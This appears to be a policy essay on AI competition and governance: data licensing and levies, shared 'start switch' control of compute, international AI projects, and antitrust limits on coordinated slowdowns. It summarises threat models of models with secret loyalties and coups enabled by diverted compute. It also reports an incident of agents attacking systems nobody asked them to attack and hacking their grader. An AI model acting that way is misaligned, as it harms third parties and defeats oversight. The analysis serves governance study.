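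Machine-readable terms avoid most of the cost of negotiating licences. In 2025 Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a website put its terms in a file for crawlers. The site can allow free use, ask for credit, or charge each time a crawler copies a page or a model uses it in an answer. A start-up can see the same posted price as Google and doesn't have to negotiate.

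Crawlers can ignore an opt-out file, but Cloudflare, which by Radsch's account routes about 20% of web traffic, has begun blocking AI crawlers by default. This gives its customers a practical way to refuse. In the EU, developers may generally mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has objected, and the objection can be machine-readable. *Position* (2026) goes further, proposing a compulsory signal on every work and strict liability for anyone who collects data without explicit permission. That would strengthen creators' bargaining position, but it would also treat silence as refusal, so newcomers would lose access to every work whose owner never responded.

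Posted terms also come too late to treat all developers equally, because the leading developers gathered much of their data when nobody was charging for it. Stephens writes in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI* that the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson makes this objection to collective licences in general. The Copyright Clearance Center in the United States already offers a collective licence for AI, but it covers companies' internal use of works rather than the training of models for sale.

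### India's blanket licence

A *compulsory licence* lets developers use works without the owner's consent if they pay a fee that the state sets or approves. India proposed one in a December 2025 working paper. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that the government's panel rejected both a broad exemption for training and an exemption for commercial data mining.

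The proposed licence would work as follows:

1. A developer trains on any copyrighted work that it can lawfully access. The owner can't opt out, and the developer pays nothing yet.
2. When the developer starts earning money from the model, it owes a fixed percentage of its worldwide revenue, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI copyright licensing one nation one license one payment framework* (2025).
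3. A committee that the government appoints sets the percentage.
4. A new non-profit body collects the money. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* explains that its members would be collecting societies, one for each class of work, such as music or books.
5. The money goes to the owners of the works.

This almost completely solves the licensing paradox, since an entrant gets the same data as the leader and pays little until it succeeds. But creators lose their leverage because they can no longer refuse, and they would have to persuade a committee instead.

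Critics in India object to other parts of the plan. In its *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), the Takshashila Institution warns that a charge on worldwide revenue would push Indian start-ups abroad as they grew. It also doubts that a single official body can find the right price or get the money to creators, and cites a labour welfare fund that collected 52 billion rupees without paying it out. The first objection is easy to meet by charging only for sales in India. The second is harder because a body without competitors has little reason to pay out quickly.

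The case for compulsory licensing rests partly on a model that Peukert built for the European Parliament in *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025). In the model, an AI service is worth more if it can train on a large share of existing works and if creators keep producing new ones. A compulsory licence gives developers all the existing works and pays creators enough to keep producing. With Peukert's illustrative numbers, it produces $98.8 billion of total benefit a year, compared with $84.6 billion under voluntary licensing. Letting developers use works for free produces $79.8 billion, or $73.9 billion if creators can opt out.

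Almost all of the gain goes to consumers. Creators' net gain falls from $32.2 billion a year under voluntary licences to $3 million under compulsory ones, because the compulsory fee only just covers the cost of making new works. Publishers that can negotiate for themselves might therefore oppose the policy even though it maximises total benefit. Peukert, who belongs to two German collecting societies, says the figures are illustrations and not policy advice. The figures imply AI sales of only about $4.5 billion a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter of 2026. Creators' $2.2 billion in royalties would be almost half of those sales, but about 2% of sales in a $100 billion industry.

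India's proposal has stalled. The committee's second paper, promised by February 2026, was still unfinished in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). On 24 July, the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from ANI, an Indian news agency. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge provisionally found the training lawful under an existing exception, and thought that having to get licences from many sources would make language models uneconomic.

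Both sides have challenged the ruling. ANI says the judge applied American-style fair use instead of India's narrower "fair dealing" (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). OpenAI wants the court to rule that Indian copyright law can't cover training done overseas (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI*, 2026). Because the judge ruled provisionally and on the facts of ANI's case, developers might still need licences in other cases even if the July ruling stands. If OpenAI's argument succeeds, a fee would have to depend on where a company sells its model, or developers could avoid it by training abroad.

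### A levy on unexplained capability

A licence pays the owners of particular works. A levy can also collect payment for data with no obvious owner, such as forum posts and records of what people click. In June 2026 Vincent proposed a tax based on the assumption that any very capable commercial model owes much of its value to data the public created. A company could reduce the tax by showing that its model's abilities came from data it obtained fairly.

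Vincent gives the example of a system that earns $10 billion a year in *rents*, meaning profits beyond what the owner would need to stay in business. The tax authority presumes that common data contributed 50% of these rents, so $5 billion is taxable. If the company proves that half of that contribution came from licensed or otherwise accountable data, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. At a hypothetical tax rate of 10%, this saves the company $250 million.

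To prove it, a company would list its datasets, show how it acquired each one, and record how much the model trained on each. It would then train versions of the model on different mixtures of data and measure which abilities changed. More capable models would require more evidence. Tax authorities would set the rules, and independent auditors would review the evidence.

Unlike a tax on chips, the levy would give developers a reason to license data and keep good records. But the audit experiments are expensive, and they could bring back the licensing paradox. A company with $20 million in rents could save at most $1 million at the same tax rate, which might not cover the audit. Vincent suggests special treatment for small, open and non-profit developers. A company might also cut its bill by buying a licence from its own subsidiary, or by training on another model's output and calling the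 data its own. Vincent would therefore scrutinise internal licences and subject synthetic data to the same obligations as its sources.

Levies on technology can also go out of date. In 1992 the US Congress put a royalty on digital audio recorders and blank media, but listeners soon moved to computers and MP3 players, which the law didn't cover. The recorders passed through the market quickly, according to notes Tushnet (2026) took at a copyright panel. A tax on a model's abilities should stay relevant longer than a tax on a device, although Vincent accepts that ability may one day stop being a good sign that a model depends on human data.

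### What share of a model's value comes from data

Vincent's 50% is a placeholder, and it is hard to find a much better figure. One method is to remove a contributor and measure how much value is lost. In the example of the two news archives, removing either one loses $10 million, so paying each archive that amount would leave $90 million of the $110 million unallocated. With data and compute, the method allocates too much. A model is worth nothing without either, so each would be credited with the whole value.

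The *Shapley value*, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids both errors. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and pays each one the average of what it adds:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Sᵢ and i) − v(Sᵢ)]

Here n is the number of contributors, Sᵢ is the group that arrived before contributor i, v is the value a group can produce, and the sum runs over all n! orders. A news archive that arrives first adds $100 million, and one that arrives second adds $10 million. Each archive therefore gets the average, $55 million, and the two payments add up to the full $110 million.

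If data and compute are both essential, each gets 50%, the same as Vincent's placeholder. But if engineers are equally essential, data's share drops to a third, and if the calculation also splits compute into chips and data centres, data's share drops to a quarter. Although the mathematics is exact, data's share depends on how the person doing the calculation divides up the contributors.

Dividing the data's share among its sources is easier to define but takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation for 30 sources would require a separate model for each of more than a billion combinations. Jia and colleagues suggest training small models on samples and extrapolating, though they don't know how well this works for all kinds of data and tasks. Poor records are another problem. Jia and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,800 datasets, over 70% of which had no licence information.

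*Position* proposes that a collecting body weight its royalties by Shapley values, which might be feasible for a few hundred publishers but makes little sense for individuals. For example, a 10% tax on Vincent's $5 billion would raise $500 million, or about ten cents for each of 5 billion internet users. Vincent prefers to pay the money into national funds or an international fund, and Chan and colleagues would give grants to people who keep contributing to the commons.

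## Dividing control of compute among several parties

A national data trust, a state cloud or a compute regulator would shift power over data or compute from companies to whoever runs the new institution. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies might capture a central authority over compute, and that governments with centralised power have often used it to entrench inequality and suppress dissent. Constitutions deal with this danger by requiring several bodies to agree before anyone can act. Some researchers want to apply the same principle to compute.

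### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Past coups needed soldiers to obey and civil servants to keep the state running, so a plot could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that did the same work would remove this obstacle.

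A president or general could replace staff with AI that obeys only them. The head of an AI company could train models with a secret loyalty. Those models might pass security tests, enter military systems and later act on that loyalty. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its superhuman skill at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain enough power to stage a coup.

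Compute matters most for this kind of exclusive access because the number of copies of a model that a group can run depends on its chips. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anyone who secretly diverted 1% of them would have had three times the capacity of Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer.

The argument assumes that AI becomes better than people at these tasks, that it obeys illegal orders, and that nobody else has comparable AI. The last assumption looks doubtful while open-weight models are only a few months behind. But a few months might be long enough for a coup, and the gap could widen. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expect security agencies to press developers not to release the weights of models that could help someone build weapons.

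Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to enforce rules against such misuse, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one supplier's model would then affect only some of those systems. But these measures mostly concern finished models, so somebody who controlled enough chips could train another model without the rules.

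### A shared start switch

Sastry and colleagues discuss a way to prevent that, which they call speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases. Several parties would share the "start switch" for very large training runs:

1. Each party, such as a regulator, an independent auditor or an international body, holds a secret digital key.
2. A developer tells the parties what it plans to train and how it will manage the risks.
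3. Each party that approves signs the plan with its key.
4. The chips check the signatures and start only if they are all there. In a looser version, a set number of signatures would be enough.

A contract or a law could achieve something similar without new chips, by forbidding cloud companies from switching on a large cluster until the parties approve. Sastry and colleagues would have cloud companies enforce the conditions but regulators set them, because a cloud company earns money when it approves a customer's request. This arrangement works poorly for developers such as Google and Meta, which own their data centres and would be enforcing the rule against themselves.

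A hardware version would put a small extra processor on every chip to hold a digital licence. If the regulator didn't renew the licence, the chip would slow down or stop.

The signing technology is mature. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, can use the master key that secures the system only when at least three of seven trusted people take part. Ensuring that the chips run what the parties signed is much harder. A developer could describe one model and train another, or split a huge run into jobs that each look small. Anyone who stole the keys or found a flaw in the extra processor might be able to shut down computing that hospitals and banks rely on. The rule also wouldn't cover chips already sold, although these are a shrinking share of the total.

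The parties also need to know enough about a run to judge it, but those details would be valuable to competitors. Sastry and colleagues suggest research on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which would let a developer prove a claim about a run, such as that it stays below a certain size, without revealing anything else.

One precedent for dividing control of compute is the permissive action link, an electronic lock on nuclear weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in NATO countries, so that neither a rogue officer nor the host country could use the weapons without permission. But an American president can still order a launch alone, so the locks offer little reassurance about a coup led by a president.

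### Choosing how many must agree

If a run needs approval from k of n parties, then k parties must collude to misuse the system, and n − k + 1 can block a run. With five parties and three required approvals, both numbers are three.

Suppose each party has a 10% chance of approving a harmful run, because somebody has bribed, threatened or fooled it, and a 20% chance of refusing a good one. If the parties decide independently, these invented numbers give the following results.

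| Approvals needed | Parties needed for misuse | Parties needed to block | Chance a harmful run goes ahead | Chance a good run is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 67% |

Raising the threshold from three to four makes a harmful run about 19 times less likely to go ahead, but it makes the parties more than four times as likely to block a good one. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful, the higher threshold is worth it only when a harmful run does at least 2,500 times as much damage as blocking a good one. That could be true of a run that would help somebody seize a country, but not of ordinary commercial training.

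Adding parties can reduce both errors. With nine parties and five approvals required, the chance that a harmful run goes ahead falls to 0.09% and the chance of blocking a good one falls to 2%. But each new party is another place where secrets can leak.

These figures hold only if the parties decide independently, so who appoints them can matter more than how many have to agree. If a president appoints three of the five parties and those three always vote together, the chance that a harmful run gets three approvals rises from 0.9% to 10%.

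Vetoes also give their holders bargaining power. A party could refuse a harmless run until the developer offered it a share of the chips. Sastry and colleagues note that well-meant vetoes have often blocked useful projects, including some that served the same goals as the veto.

### What "CERN for AI" can mean

Countries have shared expensive machines before. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, achieved what no single country could have done alone, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries can share the fixed cost of training AI in the same way. Ten countries that split a $5 billion training run would pay $500 million each.

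People now apply the CERN comparison to very different plans.

| Design | Members | Where the compute is | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAIN | Swiss, Finnish, wider European and African institutions | Supercomputers that members already run | Researchers who lack access, through joint projects |
| European "CERN for AI" (Centre for Future Generations) | European countries, with like-minded partners | One to five new hubs | Participating governments and businesses |
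| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Mid-sized economies outside the US and China | As far as possible in member countries | Members, with guaranteed access |
| "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | The US and eight other founders, with others able to buy in | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Shareholders, with 10% for countries in good standing |

Only ICAIN, the International Computation and AI Network, already exists. It is a decentralised network, though ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions that people describe it as a "CERN for AI". Its founders include the Swiss foreign ministry, supercomputing centres in Switzerland and Finland, and Data Science Africa, a network of African researchers (ETH Zurich, 2024). Its first pilot projects date from 2024 (CSC, *ICAIN*), and one, led by Data Science Africa, uses AI to help farming withstand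 climate change. The owners of the supercomputers still control them, so ICAIN spreads access to compute more than control over it.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes something much bigger, a "CERN for AI". *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips at no more than five sites. That is equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, fewer than Anthropic had in December 2025. *EU needs a CERN moment* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years.

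*Building CERN for AI* models the institution's management on ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives individual programme managers great freedom to choose projects. This helps work move quickly but is nearly the opposite of joint control, so members would probably want separate rules for the largest training runs.

Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* says that none of the EU's initiatives follow the CERN model. CERN is based on a treaty, takes only public money and is independent of any one country or company. Each member sends a scientific and a political delegate to CERN's governing council. The Centre for Future Generations would allow private co-funding after careful screening, which might pay for more chips but would also give investors some influence.

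*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues instead for a treaty that bans the most dangerous activities, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspectorate could check other people's compute without owning any, so it would have no chips to hoard, but it also wouldn't help countries without compute to get it.

### Dividing the votes

Every member of CERN has one vote, however much it pays. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a different precedent, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, tied votes to investment. The United States started with 61% of the votes in 1964, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more from other members. From 1973 no member could cast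 more than 40%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively sketches a project in which the United States would hold 52% of the shares. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have 15% between them. Another 10% would go to outside countries that earn good standing by not training frontier models. Countries and companies could buy the other 23%, but companies would get no votes.

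The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could also block any major decision.

The United States could meet the two-thirds threshold on its own if companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, because it would then hold 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. Only the six-founder rule would restrain it, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that rule. A cap like Intelsat's would be safer, but Forethought set the American share at 52% to make the project politically feasible.

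In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China should jointly back one laboratory. If every large computing run needed both governments' consent, neither could misuse the laboratory alone, but either could stop its work during an unrelated dispute.

### The power of the host country

A treaty can't physically stop a country from seizing a data centre on its own territory. Forethought's plan tries to discourage this by giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If each leader could use them alone, any one of nine governments could halt the project, which is the worst case of the deadlock problem.

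The plan would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock them. This protects stored weights well. But the chips need a usable copy while the model is running, and the host could try to take that copy unless the hardware kept it secret.

Abecassis and colleagues would avoid compute located in non-member countries or owned by foreign companies. They accept renting at first, but warn that renting makes members more vulnerable over time. Owning enough will be difficult. They count 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. These counts cover less than a tenth of the compute in operation, so they are only a rough guide to each country's share.

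Hosts can also exclude neighbouring countries. Swissinfo reports that the EU already excludes non-members from projects it considers strategic, such as those in cyber security, and that the same could happen in AI to Switzerland, one of CERN's two host countries.

### Poorer countries and the finished models

Under Forethought's plan, countries in good standing would divide half of their 10% share equally and half by population. Suppose the project earned a profit of $100 billion and 190 countries qualified. A country with 50 million of the world's 8 billion people would get $58 million, or a little over a dollar a person. The United States would get $52 billion, about $150 a person, although it would have paid for most of the project. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so most poor countries would receive some income without having a say in how the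 project is run.

Computing time may be worth more than money to African research institutions. The Science for Africa Foundation surveyed 67 research institutions in 28 African countries and rated the continent's readiness for scientific computing at 40.1%. Over 83% of the institutions were interested in joining a shared network. The rules for dividing such a resource determine who benefits from it, as the University of Cape Town's *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* points out.

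Choosing only the strongest proposals would favour teams that have already had plenty of compute. A jointly owned facility could instead reserve a fixed share for poorer members and let them decide how to divide it. A tenth of the European facility described above would be almost four times the size of JUPITER, the German supercomputer.

Members also need rights to the models. In Forethought's plan, the project owns the models and outsiders in good standing can buy access, but the project could cut those outsiders off. Abecassis and colleagues would guarantee members access, partly because foreign models come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, prohibits most military uses. Giving each member a full copy of the weights would be the strongest guarantee, but any member could then leak them. Members would also need chips to run the models, and Stinckwich and colleagues' plan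 for public-interest compute includes this use.

Under Forethought's proposal, members would promise not to train any model with more than 1,000 septillion calculations without the project's permission. Training GPT-6 Astra took 940 septillion. The aim is to give the project a temporary monopoly, which would leave time to deal with risks. Forethought concedes that this could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The weakness in the voting rules is more serious because there would be no rival developer to turn to if the checks failed.

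### Separating powers within one country

A government can divide control of its own compute without a treaty. One body would allocate chips, another would audit how people used them, and a third would hear appeals.

Suppose the allocation board gives 30% of a public cluster to a start-up whose founder is a friend of the chair. The auditor can demand the board's emails, and a rejected university can ask the appeals body to overturn the award, but only if the university knows about the award. The board should therefore publish who applied, how much each applicant asked for and received, and why. Published records can also show whether researchers who criticise the government rarely get time on the cluster. Dividing these powers among three bodies won't achieve much if one minister appoints all of them.

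Limiting each user's share of compute would reduce the damage from a bad decision but slow down large projects. Training Kimi K2.5 would take about 20 days on a quarter of JUPITER, compared with five on the whole machine. India allocated Sarvam 4,096 chips, about 11% of its national pool, so even a fairly strict limit would leave room for serious work. The rule would have to treat companies with the same owner as one user. The board could allow exceptions by a larger majority, with published reasons.

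Limiting private holdings is harder. Google had about 5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To meet a 20% limit, it could sell a million of them or wait until the world total reached 25 million. While it waited, it couldn't add more chips, even if no other company was ready to, so the limit could prolong a shortage. One country also couldn't easily enforce a limit on chips abroad.

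### Testing the "Digital Gorilla" proposal

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a broader scheme modelled on the American constitution. It treats some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and companies. The institutions it proposes can be useful even to someone who rejects that idea. Central bodies would provide stability, and local and competing ones would leave room for experiment.

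One of the scheme's central bodies would be an independent overseer that could demand documents and testimony. The overseer is probably the most useful part of the scheme against exclusive access, because if it could inspect computing records, it might notice an executive diverting 1% of a company's chips. The scheme also includes public AI infrastructure.

Communities could veto the use of AI in their own areas, but that wouldn't affect a training run elsewhere. Extending the veto to training would cause deadlock. If 50 communities each had an independent 5% chance of refusing a shared run, at least one would refuse 92% of the time.

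*Sunset clauses*, which end an AI system's authority unless somebody renews it, would work better for compute. Suppose revoking a company's access to a public cluster takes four votes on a five-member board. Two supportive members can then protect that access indefinitely. If access expires every year unless four members vote to renew it, the company needs the support of four. The drawback is that developers may not start long projects if they could lose their chips halfway through.

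Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also want measures of concentration to trigger intervention, but set no thresholds. A common index adds up the squares of every owner's percentage share, so a complete monopoly scores 10,000. If Google owns 25% of the world's compute and the other four hyperscalers divide another 46% equally, the five contribute 1,154 points, and smaller owners can add only about 300 more. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so a trigger set at that level would not be met. A trigger that applied when five owners held 60% would have been met by early 2024. If a legislature let officials choose the threshold, it would be delegating most of the decision to them.

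Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They want central bodies to be small and powerful, and local ones to move quickly. A deadline would help, but the law must also specify what happens when a committee misses it. If silence counts as approval, a developer gains by sending the committee more paperwork than it can review in time. But a single slow official can block a request if silence counts as refusal. It would make sense to treat silence as approval for small requests and as refusal for the few runs large enough to need several parties' consent.

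## Whether spreading the inputs makes AI harder to keep safe

Independent committees can examine all of the largest training runs only if there are few of them. If the measures against monopoly work, more developers will be able to attempt such runs. Some people fear that this would make AI harder to supervise and easier to misuse, while others think a few dominant developers are the greater danger.

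### How many places an inspector would have to watch

A regulator that wants to know who could train a frontier model has only a few companies to question, because TSMC makes nearly all AI chips and five companies own most of them.

Most remedies for monopoly would preserve that advantage. Forcing a cloud company to serve its rivals or split off its AI laboratory wouldn't move its chips. Spreading ownership would matter more, but perhaps less than people expect. Training GPT-6 Astra would take about six months on 100,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed. The 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 could form at most 200 clusters of that size. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material at more than a thousand sites, so inspecting 200 clusters might be feasible, though the stock of chips is growing fast.

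Training a model slightly behind the frontier takes far fewer chips. At that speed, a cluster of 1,360 H100s could train Kimi K2.5 in about 83 days, and those 20 million chips could form more than 14,000 such clusters. Concentrated ownership therefore helps a regulator track the leading developers, but is much less useful for controlling what other developers can do a few months later.

### What an extra developer adds to the risk

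Competition can push developers to cut corners on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes a race to the bottom in which each company would be better off if all were careful, but none wants to be careful alone. Felstead cites a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams gain speed by skimping on precautions. In this model, the danger can increase when more teams join, especially if taking risks matters more than skill, or when teams know how far along the others are.

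This is theory, and the race is already under way. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called it a blessing in March 2026 that there were "at least five frontier AI labs" that kept overtaking each other, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Adding a sixth developer probably changes the pace much less than adding a second, which turns a monopoly into a race.

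Each developer is also one more place where something can go wrong. How much this matters depends on how the damage from a failure varies with the developer's size. Suppose every developer has a 2% chance of a serious failure each year, and a failure at a developer with the whole market would do 100 units of damage. With n equal developers, the expected yearly damage is

E = n × 0.02 × 100 × (1/n)^β

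where β measures how strongly the damage depends on market share. All these numbers are invented.

| Type of failure | β | 1 developer | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a model that can help design a virus | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| A fault stops customers' work | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| An executive uses the company's AI to seize power | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Spreading capability raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one model, however few customers it has, but it lowers the risk of someone seizing power, because that takes an overwhelming advantage. Racing would raise each developer's 2% chance of failure. If ten developers each had a 6% chance, the first row would reach 60, while the last would rise only to 0.6.

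The middle row is probably too favourable to concentration. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If CrowdStrike had been smaller, unaffected airlines and hospitals could have taken over more of the work of those it hit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He warns against treating this as one company's failure, because similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If developers share the same weaknesses, their failures aren't independent. That would complicate both sides' arguments, because having one developer instead of five wouldn't remove the weaknesses, but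 having twenty would give them more chances to cause harm.

Concentration weakens scrutiny too. Narechania and Sitaraman include damage to national security among the harms of an unregulated AI oligopoly. One reason to agree is that a government can't credibly threaten to suspend its only supplier. But a few skilled evaluators can cover five companies much more thoroughly than fifty.

### Research access is a smaller risk than frontier training

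Even generous grants of public compute can let many outsiders study and criticise the leading developers' models without enabling them to build a competitor at the frontier. A grant of 50,000 H100-hours is generous by the standards of public research programmes, but at 30% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed it provides only about 0.1 septillion calculations. If all of the roughly 900 teams that NAIRR has served got that much and pooled it, they would have about a tenth of the compute that GPT-6 Astra took.

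People can still do harm with small amounts of compute if the weights of a capable model are public. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Restricting research grants would hardly have stopped them. The risk in such cases depends on which weights developers release, and a regulator can control that without limiting who gets chips.

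Shared data raises fewer safety concerns. Google's search records show which pages people find useful, and a rival that gets access to them comes no closer to building a weapon. Some biological datasets may deserve tighter rules, though. The conflict between spreading the inputs and keeping AI safe is therefore mostly about who can train frontier models.

### Developers ask to slow down together

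In 2026 the leading developers proposed restraining competition for the sake of safety. Amodei's September essay set out three steps, which did not include halting training. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access that employees have. Then developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states.

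Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei wanted the US government to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day. Altman added that the work needn't wait for an exemption.

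The case for acting together is that a company slowing down alone mostly changes who is in front. For example, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) later announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks before starting to train its next model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

On 18 September, six days after the first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make these products in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies lobbying for regulation or even for an exemption,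 but they do object to rivals agreeing among themselves first.

The plaintiffs' hardest task will be to prove an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to allege facts that suggest one, and similar behaviour isn't enough. Amodei's essay presents coordination as a future step that needs government support, which reads more like a proposal than a deal. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described the pressure not to slow down alone, but it asked the government to act.

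Public proposals still carry legal risk. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a coupon publisher, of using a call with investors to invite its main rival to collude, although the rival hadn't accepted. Only the FTC can bring that kind of case, so it doesn't help the subscribers.

### Why an effective pause looks like a cartel

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could easily count as an agreement to limit output.

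Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. If each decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute, but no company can be sure the others will stop. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. A formal pact among the developers is the riskiest. The commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove a conspiracy.

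Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

The earlier *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* mostly proposes narrower cooperation than Amodei's second step. Felstead lists seven forms, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents to one another, sharing safety methods, setting technical standards and pausing. Only the pause directly limits what companies sell. Some of the others have already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members that March.

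Pooling compute for safety work is the most interesting item on the list, because it would also help smaller laboratories afford thorough tests. Much depends on who can join. Felstead lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If they share safety techniques only with each other, a newcomer must rediscover them at its own expense. They could avoid this by publishing what they learn. They should not tell each other their release dates or their progress towards new abilities, both to protect competition and because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge can intensify a race.

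### The charge of "moat-digging"

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that large AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want more regulation and less antitrust law at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

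Congress is divided over an antitrust exemption for AI. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would support one.

Critics of the administration's AI policy have made similar accusations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure is dangerous, but observes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose instead to structure the safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

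The companies have a financial motive. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, so an agreement that let it safely spend 10% less would save it about $4 billion a year. The safety concern may still be sincere, but given that motive, sincerity is a poor test of whether to grant an exemption.

A better test is how the agreement would affect companies that are behind. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some measure and a follower's scores 80. If the agreement sets a ceiling of 100 for a year, the follower can catch up. If it limits everyone to 10% improvement a year, the leader reaches 110 and the follower 88, so the gap grows from 20 points to 22. Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress is closer to the second kind of agreement, which protects the leader's advantage, although much would depend on the details.

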